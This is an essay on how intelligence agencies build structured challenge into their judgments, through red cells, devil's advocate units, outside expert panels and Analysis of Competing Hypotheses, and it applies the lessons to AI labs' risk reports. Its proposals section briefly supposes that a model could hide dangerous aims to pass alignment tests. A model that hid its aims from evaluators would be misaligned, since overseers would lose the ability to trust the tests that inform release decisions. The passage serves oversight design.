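Days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Tenet set up the Red Cell, a small CIA unit told to think unconventionally and provoke its readers. In a talk on *Red Team*, his Council on Foreign Relations book, Micah Zenko says the original six or seven members deliberately included no terrorism experts, because experts are often the least likely to see another way to frame a problem. The unit stamped its papers differently from ordinary analysis so that nobody would mistake them for the CIA's official view. Feith's office could have avoided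 much of its trouble by marking its own papers in a similar way.

The Red Cell has lasted, and Clement, in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, reports that it expanded from terrorism to most regions and subjects. One of its papers, from February 2010, was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". Zenko says the unit has "tremendous appeal and traction", but he also thinks readers get used to being provoked. Richard Haass, who interviewed him, worried that officials can easily dismiss a unit labeled contrarian. Since the papers are meant to provoke thought and mostly stay secret, outsiders can't check how often they were right or changed a decision.

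Having the unit did not guarantee a challenge to the most important judgments. In the days before the invasion of Iraq, the Red Cell wrote about what might happen if Saddam Hussein went into exile. The Senate's 2004 inquiry found that the agencies had not used red teams or devil's advocates to test their belief that he had active weapons programmes.

### Israel's review unit before 7 October 2023

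Israel created its permanent unit much earlier. Its military intelligence service had wrongly expected that Egypt and Syria would not attack in 1973, and an official inquiry into that mistake led to the unit, known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite seems true". The unit can send its papers directly to senior decision-makers, so the analysts it disagrees with cannot block them.

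In September 2023 most Israeli officials believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred from starting a war. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's chief challenged this belief four times:

- He sent senior military and political leaders written papers on 21 and 26 September.
- He made the same case at an annual intelligence assessment meeting on 26 September.
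- He repeated it the next day at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had strong reason to remember his warnings as clear. But other people received the papers, and The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024) also reports two written assessments. As described, the assessments gave Hamas's motive for a confrontation but did not give a date or describe a mass invasion.

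A sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit had more specific evidence. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes the sergeant's warning, shortly before the attack, that a Hamas plan was no longer "only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Together, the evidence of a motive and the evidence of a plan would have made a much stronger case than either warning did alone. It is unclear whether the review unit knew about the sergeant's work.

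The unit had also lost influence. *7 October* (Bar, 2024) says that the army had reduced the unit's staff and the rank of its commander, and that the unit was no longer relevant by October 2023. The Cipher Brief puts its size at a handful of people. Senior officers may find it easier to ignore a warning from a small office under a junior commander.

Rank also wouldn't solve the problem of false alarms. A unit whose job is to disagree will raise many of them, and its readers know this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of a major attack in a given month, and that the unit warns before 80% of attacks but also in 30% of quiet months. After a warning, the chance of an attack is only about 5%. A general could reasonably still think an attack unlikely, but a 5% chance of a disaster would justify modest precautions, such as keeping more soldiers near the border over a holiday.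 Leaders will miss the need for such precautions if they ask only whether they agree with the warning.

### The 2011 check on bin Laden's location

By early 2011 the CIA had traced a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden was living there, but nobody had a clear picture of his face. Shortly before President Obama had to decide on a raid, Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, arranged for a small group of analysts who had not worked on the case to review the evidence. Whether bin Laden was in the compound was a narrow question, and the raid would reveal the answer.

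Accounts of the deliberations give these estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there:

| Person or group | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team on the case | 95% |
| Many of the other analysts | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% |
| Lowest estimate from the fresh review | 40% |

Morell had worked through the Iraq failure and told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than this one. The analysts had the same evidence and differed mainly in how much they trusted indirect evidence, so averaging their numbers would not have justified the confidence that several independent sources would. Obama treated the odds as about even. He later told the journalist Mark Bowden that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty".

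Whether the low estimate should have stopped the raid depends on how the benefit of success compared with the harm of raiding the wrong house. If Obama thought the benefit was twice as large as the harm, he should have gone ahead at any probability above one third, and even the most sceptical reviewer's estimate, 40%, was higher than that. If he thought the two were equal, he needed a probability above 50%, and it mattered a great deal whether the 40% estimate was right.

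Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. His presence doesn't prove the 95% estimate was the best one, because events with a 40% chance happen quite often. The review was useful mainly because Obama heard the doubts before he acted and could plan for being wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations teaching notes for Zenko's book list Red Cell analyses before the raid as an example of successful red teaming.

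### The rules after Iraq

Congress tried to make challenge routine through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The law created a director of national intelligence and required the director to assign someone to ensure that the agencies carried out alternative analysis "as appropriate". The director also had to name a person whom analysts could approach about bias or political pressure, a role that became the analytic ombudsman.

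In 2005, a presidential commission on the Iraq failure went further, saying in a passage Marchio quotes that contrarian groups "must be licensed to be troublesome". It also said these groups should not always take a harder line than the official view, and it faulted Team B for doing so.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned these ideas into standards for written analysis in 2007. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives where appropriate. The 2015 revision requires special attention to alternatives when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have a large impact. It also defines "unlikely" as a 20–45% probability, "likely" as 55–80% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. On that scale, people who looked at the same evidence disagreed over whether bin Laden's presence at the Abbottabad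 compound was unlikely or almost certain.

These rules make a paper's weak points easier to find. An analyst who had to list the assumptions behind the judgment about the aluminium tubes would have given INR something specific to dispute. But an analyst can meet the standard with a paragraph on an alternative that nobody takes seriously. The directive also applies to people who write intelligence, so presidents and ministers don't have to read the alternatives or respond to them.

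The ombudsman can investigate complaints about slanted work, but often too late. In January 2021, after the 2020 US election was over, the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported that analysts had used different standards for Russian and Chinese interference in it. Some China analysts had been reluctant to bring their findings forward because they disliked the administration's policies, while Russia analysts complained that officials had softened their findings. The report usefully showed that staff as well as their bosses can slant work.

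### Preventing slant and getting an answer

| Challenge | Who set the question | Who saw the evidence | Who had to answer | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld Commission | Congress | Nine cleared outsiders | No formal duty | The agencies changed how they defined a missile threat |
| Pentagon analysis | Deputy secretary of defence | Policy staff and analysts on loan | The CIA replied to an early version but never saw the White House one | Disputed claims reached the White House unrebutted |
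| INR dissent | The Senate had requested the estimate | State Department analysts | Other agencies argued with it; policymakers owed no reply | The public version left most of it out |
| CIA Red Cell | CIA director, very broadly | Analysts from other fields | No known duty | Its effects are hard to trace |
| Israeli review unit | Largely the unit itself | Intelligence officers | No known duty | Leaders kept their assumption about Hamas |
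| Bin Laden review | Counterterrorism officials | Analysts new to the case | Obama had to decide within days | Obama weighed it and went ahead |

Access to leaders does not separate the successes from the failures. Feith's staff had excellent access, which made their slanted work more harmful. The Israeli unit could also reach top leaders, who still did not act on its warning.

The main protections against slant apply before the work reaches a leader. They include a neutral question and impartial selection, both of which Team B lacked, and a right for the criticized analysts to attach a reply to every version. With that right, White House officials would have seen the Defense Intelligence Agency's objections next to the claims from Feith's office, though the office could still have made those claims. Mixed membership also helps, but it has limits. The Rumsfeld Commission's members agreed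 on what was possible, and many readers took that as a forecast.

Whether a challenge gets an answer depends more on the person who receives it. That person could be required to reply in writing before the decision, saying which parts of the objection they accept, what evidence would change their mind and what precautions they will take in case they are wrong. Even a short summary should include any dissent that could change the decision; INR's objection needed only two or three sentences.

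A written reply takes time, so leaders can't write one to every critic. The 1975 proposal to Colby sensibly reserved the full procedure for judgments that would do serious damage if wrong. For an AI lab, that would include a decision to release a model on the grounds that its risk is low. A chief executive who had to answer the strongest objection in writing could still dismiss it, but the board would have the objection and the reply to compare if something went wrong.

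## How intelligence agencies consult outside experts

A formal challenge usually comes late, when analysts already have a judgment to defend, but agencies can also consult outsiders while still forming one. Analytic outreach is organised consultation between intelligence analysts and experts outside government. The official reason, in a directive quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is that the agencies will seldom have all the expertise their customers demand.

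Intelligence agencies give outside experts different levels of access. Those with the least access discuss unclassified questions at open conferences. Others with more access comment on drafts or get clearance to see the secret evidence. Standing panels have the most access and some say over what they study. Experts with more access are better informed but not always more independent.

### Open conferences and named associates

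The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of some 18 senior analysts and policy experts, writes National Intelligence Estimates. FAS's *National Intelligence Council* reports that the council has increasingly co-sponsored conferences with non-governmental bodies and has published unclassified work. People at these conferences see no classified material, so they can disagree in public without anyone's permission, but they can't object to a classified estimate they haven't seen.

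The NIC has also drawn on civilian experts through a Global Expertise Reserve Program, according to the reference entry *NIC (National Intelligence Council)*. The intelligence agencies have had a similar IC Associates Program. Little is public about who these associates are, which drafts they read or whether they have changed an estimate. Much more is known about an older panel that commented on drafts, because the CIA has released two internal histories describing it.

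### The Princeton consultants

In 1950 the CIA's new director, General Walter Bedell Smith, created an Office of National Estimates, with a small board to oversee the drafting of its estimates. His deputy, William Jackson, thought professors were out of touch with reality and was disgusted to see them filling the board. *General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence* (Montague, 1971) describes how Smith and Jackson then recruited a second group, of prominent people with practical experience, to criticise the most important estimates. Its first members included the diplomat George Kennan and the engineer Vannevar Bush. They met at Jackson's house in Princeton, which gave the group its name.

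Couriers later delivered papers to the consultants' homes before each of their four annual meetings. Sherman Kent, who for 16 years ran the office under review, explains in a declassified CIA study why the results disappointed him. He had a reason to think little of criticism of his own office, but some of his explanations reflect badly on it.

One problem was the chairmen, who came from the office. The first, William Langer, ran the meetings like a Harvard seminar and invited little comment. His successor, Raymond Sontag, prepared carefully and listened well, but some colleagues thought he was most skilful at drawing out "almost exactly what he most wanted to hear", which he could then present to the director as expert support.

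The consultants also lacked knowledge and time. Only one or two knew much about the Middle East or Latin America. None were cleared for certain codeword material, a more restricted category of secrets. This severely handicapped them on Soviet military strength, the subject of the most important estimates. They prepared for only a few hours, although Kent believed that almost any of them could have excelled in a staff job after a few months in residence. The meetings turned into briefings, and Montague concluded that the consultants valued the office's information more than the office valued their advice.

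The consultants were not very independent either. The CIA's *Princeton Panel of Consultants*, an undated membership list, includes 14 experts. At least five of them, including Langer and Sontag, had served on the board whose work they were supposed to check. Jackson had wanted the consultants to correct the board. Langer thought the board should have the final say because the consultants were not responsible for the estimates, and the board did keep the final say.

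Kent's office asked two directors to close the panel, but they only cut the number of meetings. A later director, Richard Helms, wanted to add professors, partly to improve the CIA's poor reputation in universities. A distinguished panel can be useful to the head of an organisation even if it never changes a judgment, and an AI lab could easily be tempted to keep one for that reason. The CIA's panel improved after a new organiser recruited younger specialists in newer fields, and it lasted until the office closed in 1973.

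### MEDEA and the spy satellites

In 1990 Al Gore, then a senator, asked the CIA to consider releasing environmental information from its secret data. In 1992 the agency sponsored a review by a group of about 70 environmental scientists, which became the MEDEA programme. *The MEDEA Program* is an insiders' account by Baker, who co-chaired the original group, and Zall, the CIA officer who worked with it.

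The scientists received high-level clearances, saw the satellites' pictures, and learned about their orbits, sensors and calibration. They worked in an underground, spy-proof facility in Washington, according to *Environmental security intelligence* (Barnard, Johnson and Porter, 2021). This access let them notice what was missing. The oceanographer Walter Munk complained that the agencies had shown him military targets when he needed pictures of the oceans. The agencies then collected about 1,800 new images of subjects such as sea ice, glaciers and deforestation. Someone who had read only a finished report would have been much less likely to ask for different pictures.

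MEDEA's early work led President Clinton to release more than 800,000 old satellite images in 1995. At MEDEA's request, the US Navy also declassified measurements of the sea surface, which researchers used to make the first detailed digital map of the global ocean floor. The map showed a previously unknown chain of undersea mountains 1,600 kilometres long.

For newer images, engineers reduced the resolution to one metre and made sure nobody could recover the sharper original. Scientists could still measure melting ice, and foreign governments learned less about the satellites' capabilities. But releases took time, and some early MEDEA papers had problems at journals because the peer reviewers could not see the classified data. Cleared scientists may be convinced by a result but unable to persuade people who cannot see the data behind it.

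MEDEA depended on political support. The government ended it in 2001 and revived it in 2008, with help from Senator Dianne Feinstein and a new group of 45 scientists. In 2015 a CIA spokesman told Defense One that its projects were complete (*CIA Ends Its Climate Research Program*, 2015). After the first closure, satellites kept photographing the Arctic sites the scientists had chosen, because nobody had cancelled the instruction, and thousands of images accumulated over the next eight years. The scientists had top clearances and had helped to design the programme, but they thought the photography had stopped.

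MEDEA's main achievements were new data and better science. It advised the agencies on climate and security, but it isn't known for overturning any of their settled judgments.

### JASON

JASON is a group of about 70 scholars who study scientific questions for the Pentagon and other parts of the US government. It meets at least four times a year and has access to classified facilities. Its staff propose research topics, which gives the group some influence over what it studies, but a government sponsor has to agree to each study and receives the final report. JASON traditionally chooses its own new members, which protects it from the kind of selection that slanted Team B.

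JASON's work is mostly technical. WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* gives the example of a laser that helps the Air Force correct for atmospheric distortion when photographing passing spy satellites. A 2011 JASON publication explained how governments could measure other countries' carbon dioxide emissions from a distance.

JASON's weak point is its dependence on a contract, which the Pentagon decided not to renew in 2019, as Aftergood (2019) reported in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The agency in charge of US nuclear weapons kept the group going with an eight-month, $5 million contract for three studies, including one on how plutonium in warheads ages, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23*. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep consulting JASON. The Pentagon requested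 no money to do so, and the House of Representatives added $3 million, FAS reported. JASON probably survived because it had more than one possible sponsor.

JASON was still operating in 2026. HigherGov (2026), which tracks government contracts, lists a one-year order from March worth up to $7 million to support JASON. In May the Pentagon was looking for an organisation to manage the group after the existing contract expired in August, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

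| Programme | What outsiders saw | What they could influence | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC conferences | Unclassified questions | Analysts' general thinking | Unclear |
| NIC associates | Mostly not public | Not known | Unclear |
| Princeton consultants | Secret drafts, but not all the evidence | Drafts, if the board agreed | Ended in 1973 |
| MEDEA | Secret satellite and naval data | What the agencies collected and released | Ended in 2015 |
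| JASON | Classified material for particular studies | Their own reports and some topics | Operating |

The programme that photographs the sites MEDEA chose was still running in 2020, after MEDEA itself had ended. A 2019 law created a Climate Security Advisory Council inside the intelligence agencies. The council can consult outside scientists, and it reviewed the science in a 2021 National Intelligence Estimate on climate change.

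### What Directive 205 requires

Intelligence Community Directive 205 made outreach to outside experts part of an analyst's job. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the original version, *Analytic Outreach* (2008), after a presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure urged analysts to consult more widely. Under it, analysts were to know the leading experts in their fields, at home and abroad, and to seek out people with unusual views. They had to identify themselves and their agency. Agencies were supposed to have outsiders check the assumptions, logic and sometimes the evidence behind an assessment, both while analysts were working on it and afterward.

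ODNI's *Analytic Outreach* (2013) replaced a longer original. It is probably still in force, because it appears in an FAS list of directives that includes amendments made in 2025.

Neither the 2008 rules nor the 2013 version requires a single office to approve every conversation. Under the 2008 rules, each agency had an outreach coordinator, who was meant to help analysts without adding another layer of approval. But analysts had to consult security officials and managers before contacting foreigners or experts living abroad. The 2013 version also requires prior coordination for such contacts, and senior officials settle any conflict that staff can't resolve. Coordination is useful because an analyst who calls a foreign scientist may not know that another office is trying to recruit the same person as a spy.

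The counterintelligence rules in the 2008 version required analysts to report suspicious contacts and any that were more than casual. The 2013 version left most of the details to each agency. Under both versions, only people with the right clearance may see classified material. The 2008 version also barred analysts from telling uncleared experts about gaps in what the agencies can collect, or about judgments based on sensitive sources. An analyst could ask a physicist whether a certain missile design would work, but could not reveal that the agencies think a country has built it, or what evidence they lack. Without that information, the physicist could improve the analysis but could not dispute its conclusion.

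The 2008 directive warned that unreasonable restrictions could leave "debatable judgments" unchallenged. It also told agencies to reward outreach in performance appraisals. The 2013 text omits both points and asks agencies to balance risks against benefits. Individual agencies may have kept the older protections in their own rules, but it is now harder for an analyst to cite the directive against an overcautious security officer.

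### Why analysts and experts stay apart

Judging by the rules, officials expected delays and excessive checks. Under the 2008 directive, agencies had to streamline clearances and contracts for outsiders and make prepublication review, in which an agency checks analysts' papers and talks for secrets, "reasonable and expeditious". Under the law on the NIC, OpenJurist's *50 USC 4033b*, the director of national intelligence must avoid unduly intrusive security requirements for the council's private-sector experts where possible. The rules don't show how long the delays last or how many experts give up.

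Fear of career harm is harder to document, but the incentive to avoid outside contact is clear. An analyst who reports a long conversation with a foreign professor may have to answer questions about it, and can avoid them by never calling. Praise in an annual appraisal may not be enough to offset that incentive.

Experts may also get too little in return. FAS's *DNI Tells Analysts to Establish Broader Outside Ties* (2008) pointed out that the CIA barred public distribution even of unclassified, uncopyrighted publications from its Open Source Center. It argued that outsiders would not form trusted relationships with agencies that shared so little. FAS has long campaigned against government secrecy, so its criticism is unsurprising, but it is supported by the experience of MEDEA, where busy scientists gave their time and got data they badly wanted in return.

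### The National Research Council's advice

The agencies also asked a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, how to improve analysis in general. The committee's report, *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), recommended that the agencies apply findings from the behavioural and social sciences, test their analytical methods, and use evidence to decide how they hire and train staff. It also recommended that they test how well analysts work together and check that policymakers understand what analysts mean.

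Some of the proposals call for much closer contact than occasional meetings. Independent experts would work inside the agencies for limited terms, and analysts would spend time in university research groups. This would have fixed the Princeton consultants' lack of preparation. But an expert who spends a year inside an agency may adopt its assumptions, so limiting the terms is sensible.

The committee also wanted analysts to give numerical probabilities for clearly defined events, so that someone could later check them. Kent's experience shows why. In 1951 his board wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When he asked the members what this meant, one put the odds at about 80 to 20 in favour of an attack and another at 20 to 80. Later in the decade, his office spent almost three years checking about a hundred old estimates against events. The office often could not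 tell whether an estimate had been right, because it had only a newer estimate to compare it with.

Agencies had adopted structured analytical techniques without systematically testing them. The committee saw theoretical reasons why the techniques might either improve analysis or interfere with it.

### What outreach adds, and who decides

A rival team such as Team B mostly argues over evidence an agency already has, while outreach can bring in knowledge that neither the agency nor the team has. In 1992 Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric scientist, suggested using missile-warning satellites to look for wildfires. MEDEA later found that the satellites improved estimates of the number and extent of fires by about 20%. A team asked to attack an existing estimate would have had little reason to suggest this use.

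Outsiders can also question an assumption while it is still easy to change, before anyone has defended it in front of a director. If they stay in touch with the analysts, an analyst who gets a strange result knows whom to call. A rival team usually disbands after it reports, and Team B left some of the analysts too angry to want its members' advice.

The weakness is that invited experts rarely have any right to contradict the final judgment. The State Department could put its dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme into the estimate, though few people read it, whereas the Princeton consultants could only hope that the board would take their advice. Directive 205 now requires analysts to identify and cite insights from outreach when they use them, but it doesn't require anyone to mention objections that the analysts rejected.

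### What an AI lab could copy

The lowest level of outside consultation is the easiest for a lab to copy. Before drafting a risk report, the lab could publish the questions it plans to answer, its main assumptions and the results that would change its mind. It would not have to reveal any actual results.

This could have helped Anthropic with its survey on automated research. METR found faults in the wording and answer options that were visible in the blank questionnaire. If Anthropic had published it a few weeks earlier, outsiders could have pointed them out before anyone answered. Likewise, a lab could publish its list of pathways to catastrophe and ask what is missing.

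A few assumptions would be dangerous to publish, such as which kinds of attack a lab's monitoring would probably miss. The lab could show those only to reviewers working in a clean room.

A lab could also say what its risk ratings mean in numbers. Kent's scale for intelligence estimates would be too coarse, because its lowest band, "almost certainly not", was centred on 7%. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.001% chance would both fall below that band, though the first is a thousand times larger. Labs may not be able to estimate such small chances well, but even a wide range would give critics something more definite to dispute than "low".

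Named associates could comment on a redacted draft, though a lab should avoid the mistakes of the Princeton panel. It should choose associates for expertise that its staff lack, exclude former members of the team under review, and give the associates days to prepare. They should send their written comments directly to the executives who will make the decision, so that whoever wrote the draft can't pass on only the comments they like. The lab could then publish the associates' names and any remaining disagreement.

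Letting outsiders see the evidence, as MEDEA did, means trusting a few people with secrets, but those people could help the lab tell everyone else more. They could suggest a less detailed version of a redacted passage, such as a range instead of an exact figure, or an account of an incident without the technical steps. They could then confirm that the new version still supports the lab's claim.

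## Whether structured challenge makes judgments more accurate

A structured challenge is any set procedure for contesting a judgment, such as appointing a devil's advocate or giving a second team the same evidence. Intelligence agencies adopted many of these procedures after failures because they seemed sensible. Past cases can't show how much the procedures help, since nobody knows what leaders would have decided without them. Researchers can estimate this better by giving many people the same problem, having only some use a procedure, and comparing the results.

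An AI lab's risk rating needs to be accurate, but few of these experiments on structured challenge measured accuracy. A challenge can make a group talk longer, consider more options or enjoy its work less without improving its answer.

### Devil's advocates and opposing teams

Business researchers have compared three ways for a group to choose a strategy. In a consensus group, members talk until they agree. With devil's advocacy, some members propose a plan and others attack it. With dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, which makes it a small version of competitive analysis.

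Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in groups working on a business case. Groups using either of the first two methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups, but people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision. Because a business case has no correct answer, "better" meant that graders preferred the plan, which is evidence of better arguments but only indirect evidence of more accurate judgment.

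Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, suggested why conflict helped. The groups that argued did significantly better than the average of their own members working individually, but the consensus groups, which talked until everyone agreed, did not.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments also supports using conflict. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that past research found both methods better than relying on an expert's undisputed advice.

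It is much less clear which method is best. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse with 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, although the devil's advocacy groups also took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term than the other two methods did, and participants liked it most, so people don't always dislike conflict. A lab shouldn't choose between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy on this evidence.

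Structured challenge also seems to work better with practice. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy became more effective as fast-rising middle managers gained experience through repeated exercises. A lab that appoints a devil's advocate once, for its most important decision of the year, may therefore get less from the method than these experiments suggest.

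Most of these experiments also gave every group member the same information, as Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*. The methods may simply have made each person think harder about that information. In a lab with strict compartmentation, different people hold different facts, a difficulty that most of these experiments left out.

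### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured conclusion whether or not they believe the argument. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested whether that belief matters. Each participant thought she was discussing a compensation case with other people, but the experimenters had written the others' arguments in advance. She learned that two of the others agreed with her that the payment should be low. In some versions another person, B, wanted a high payment. Participants heard either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

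B's arguments were identical in both conditions, so any difference came from what participants believed about B. The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The assigned advocate mainly prompted them to find more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent was better at getting them to think in new directions.

A follow-up in 2001 measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions. It compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. Sincere dissent was more effective than all three, even the advocate who believed the argument. Being assigned to make an argument seems to weaken it, perhaps because listeners feel they can wait for the advocate to finish. The CIA managers whom Colby's staff interviewed after the 1973 war had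 worried about something similar.

This is consistent with Schwenk's meta-analysis, because an assigned critic can be worse than a sincere one and still better than none. But it doesn't establish that sincere critics lead people to the right answer, since a creative solution can be wrong. Team B's dissent was sincere, and many of its forecasts were poor.

### When each person holds part of the evidence

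A "hidden profile" is a problem in which each person's evidence points to the wrong answer but the combined evidence points to the right one. Because such a problem has a correct answer, psychologists can use it to measure whether dissent improves decisions.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had students work in groups of three to choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six facts per candidate. These included all the good points of the weaker candidates, while most of the best candidate's good points were split among the group members, so the best candidate looked slightly worse than the others to each student.

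The students wrote down their preferences before they met. The researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed, and let each group talk until it reached a unanimous decision. They analysed 135 groups.

| Group members before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All had the full evidence | 19 of 19 |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
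| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member preferred a wrong candidate. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Groups with dissent also spent less of their time repeating what everyone already knew. Having a single dissenter helped as much as having three members who all preferred different candidates.

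The 26% is about what chance would produce, though, since a group that picked one of the four candidates at random would have been right 25% of the time. Dissent without a supporter of the right answer may mostly have stopped groups from agreeing too soon on a wrong one. The large gain came when somebody already favoured the best candidate. The researchers couldn't assign those supporters entirely at random, because they had to find students who had picked that candidate from misleading evidence. Such students may have been better judges in general.

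An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement. Groups designed to disagree chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups designed to agree. But giving people conflicting evidence often didn't produce conflicting opinions, so many of the groups that were supposed to disagree didn't. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by forming groups based on people's actual opinions.

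Greitemeyer and colleagues tested assigned disagreement on similar problems. Each of 28 groups of three students made four decisions, three of which had hidden profiles. In half the groups, each member argued for one option for three minutes, then switched to another, until everyone had argued for all three. The other groups discussed the options freely. The students could earn a bonus for each correct decision.

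The assigned advocates mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in free discussion, and the difference grew with practice. But their decisions were not significantly better. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of the hidden-profile decisions were correct. In 64 of 84 cases, all three members started with the same wrong preference, and when a group had an initial majority, it nearly always chose that majority's option.

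With only 14 groups in each condition, the experiment had about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement, so it can't rule one out. The procedure improved the discussion but had no visible effect on the decisions, so someone who read only the minutes would probably have thought it was working.

Greitemeyer and colleagues cite experiments in which other simple remedies did not reduce groups' tendency to dwell on shared facts. These remedies included requiring groups to collect all the information before stating preferences, requiring them to account for their decision afterwards, and warning members that they held different information.

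A lab that splits a risk report among reviewers could create a hidden profile, where the problem shows up only when the reviewers combine what they know. Reviewers who have each seen only a reassuring part have little reason to do that. Including someone who already suspects the rating is wrong would help, as would having each reviewer list what they know that the others probably don't.

### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

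Intelligence agencies also train individual analysts to challenge themselves. The best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer. It is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. The version that British analysts learned has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations.
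2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with an explanation at the top of each column and a piece of evidence in each row. Rate how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
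6. Check whether the answer would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Say what future events would support or undermine them.

The fourth step could be very useful to an AI lab. A good alignment test result could mean that the model has no dangerous aims, or that it has such aims but hid them. An analyst who had to rate the result against each explanation would be more likely to notice that it fits both.

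The fifth step is much harder to defend. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Explanation A gets four ratings of +2 and one of −2. Explanation B gets three zeros, a +1 and a −1. ACH ranks B above A because B's negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2, even though four pieces of evidence strongly support A and almost nothing supports B.

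Heuer's rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. But in intelligence work, a single piece of evidence rarely disproves a claim, such as that a country is building a nuclear weapon, and supporting evidence should raise the claim's probability. ACH also has no step for considering how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in.

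### Tests of ACH

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested ACH on the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*. They gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The employees divided 100 points among three possible causes: a loading error, static electricity and a bomb planted by a crew member. The early evidence favoured the loading error and the bomb, while the later evidence made static electricity look more likely.

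Participants in the experiment gave more weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced this bias, but only among the 12 participants who had never worked as analysts. The experienced analysts were less biased before using ACH, so it had less to correct. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion that participants analysed. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) is a later publication of the same experiment, so the two publications count as one study.

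A more recent British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to the country's intelligence agencies, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence that came first or last. The groups were fairly small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

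In the most informative test, 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Half had just taken a half-day course in ACH and had to use it, while the others could use any method. Everyone learned what share of the population belonged to each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, were in each.

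The researchers used these figures to calculate the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. They started with each tribe's share of the population, then adjusted it for how common each of the man's characteristics was in that tribe. If the characteristics are independent, the probabilities are 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Mandel and colleagues compared these with the analysts' probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 people.

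| Measure | Used ACH | Chose their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
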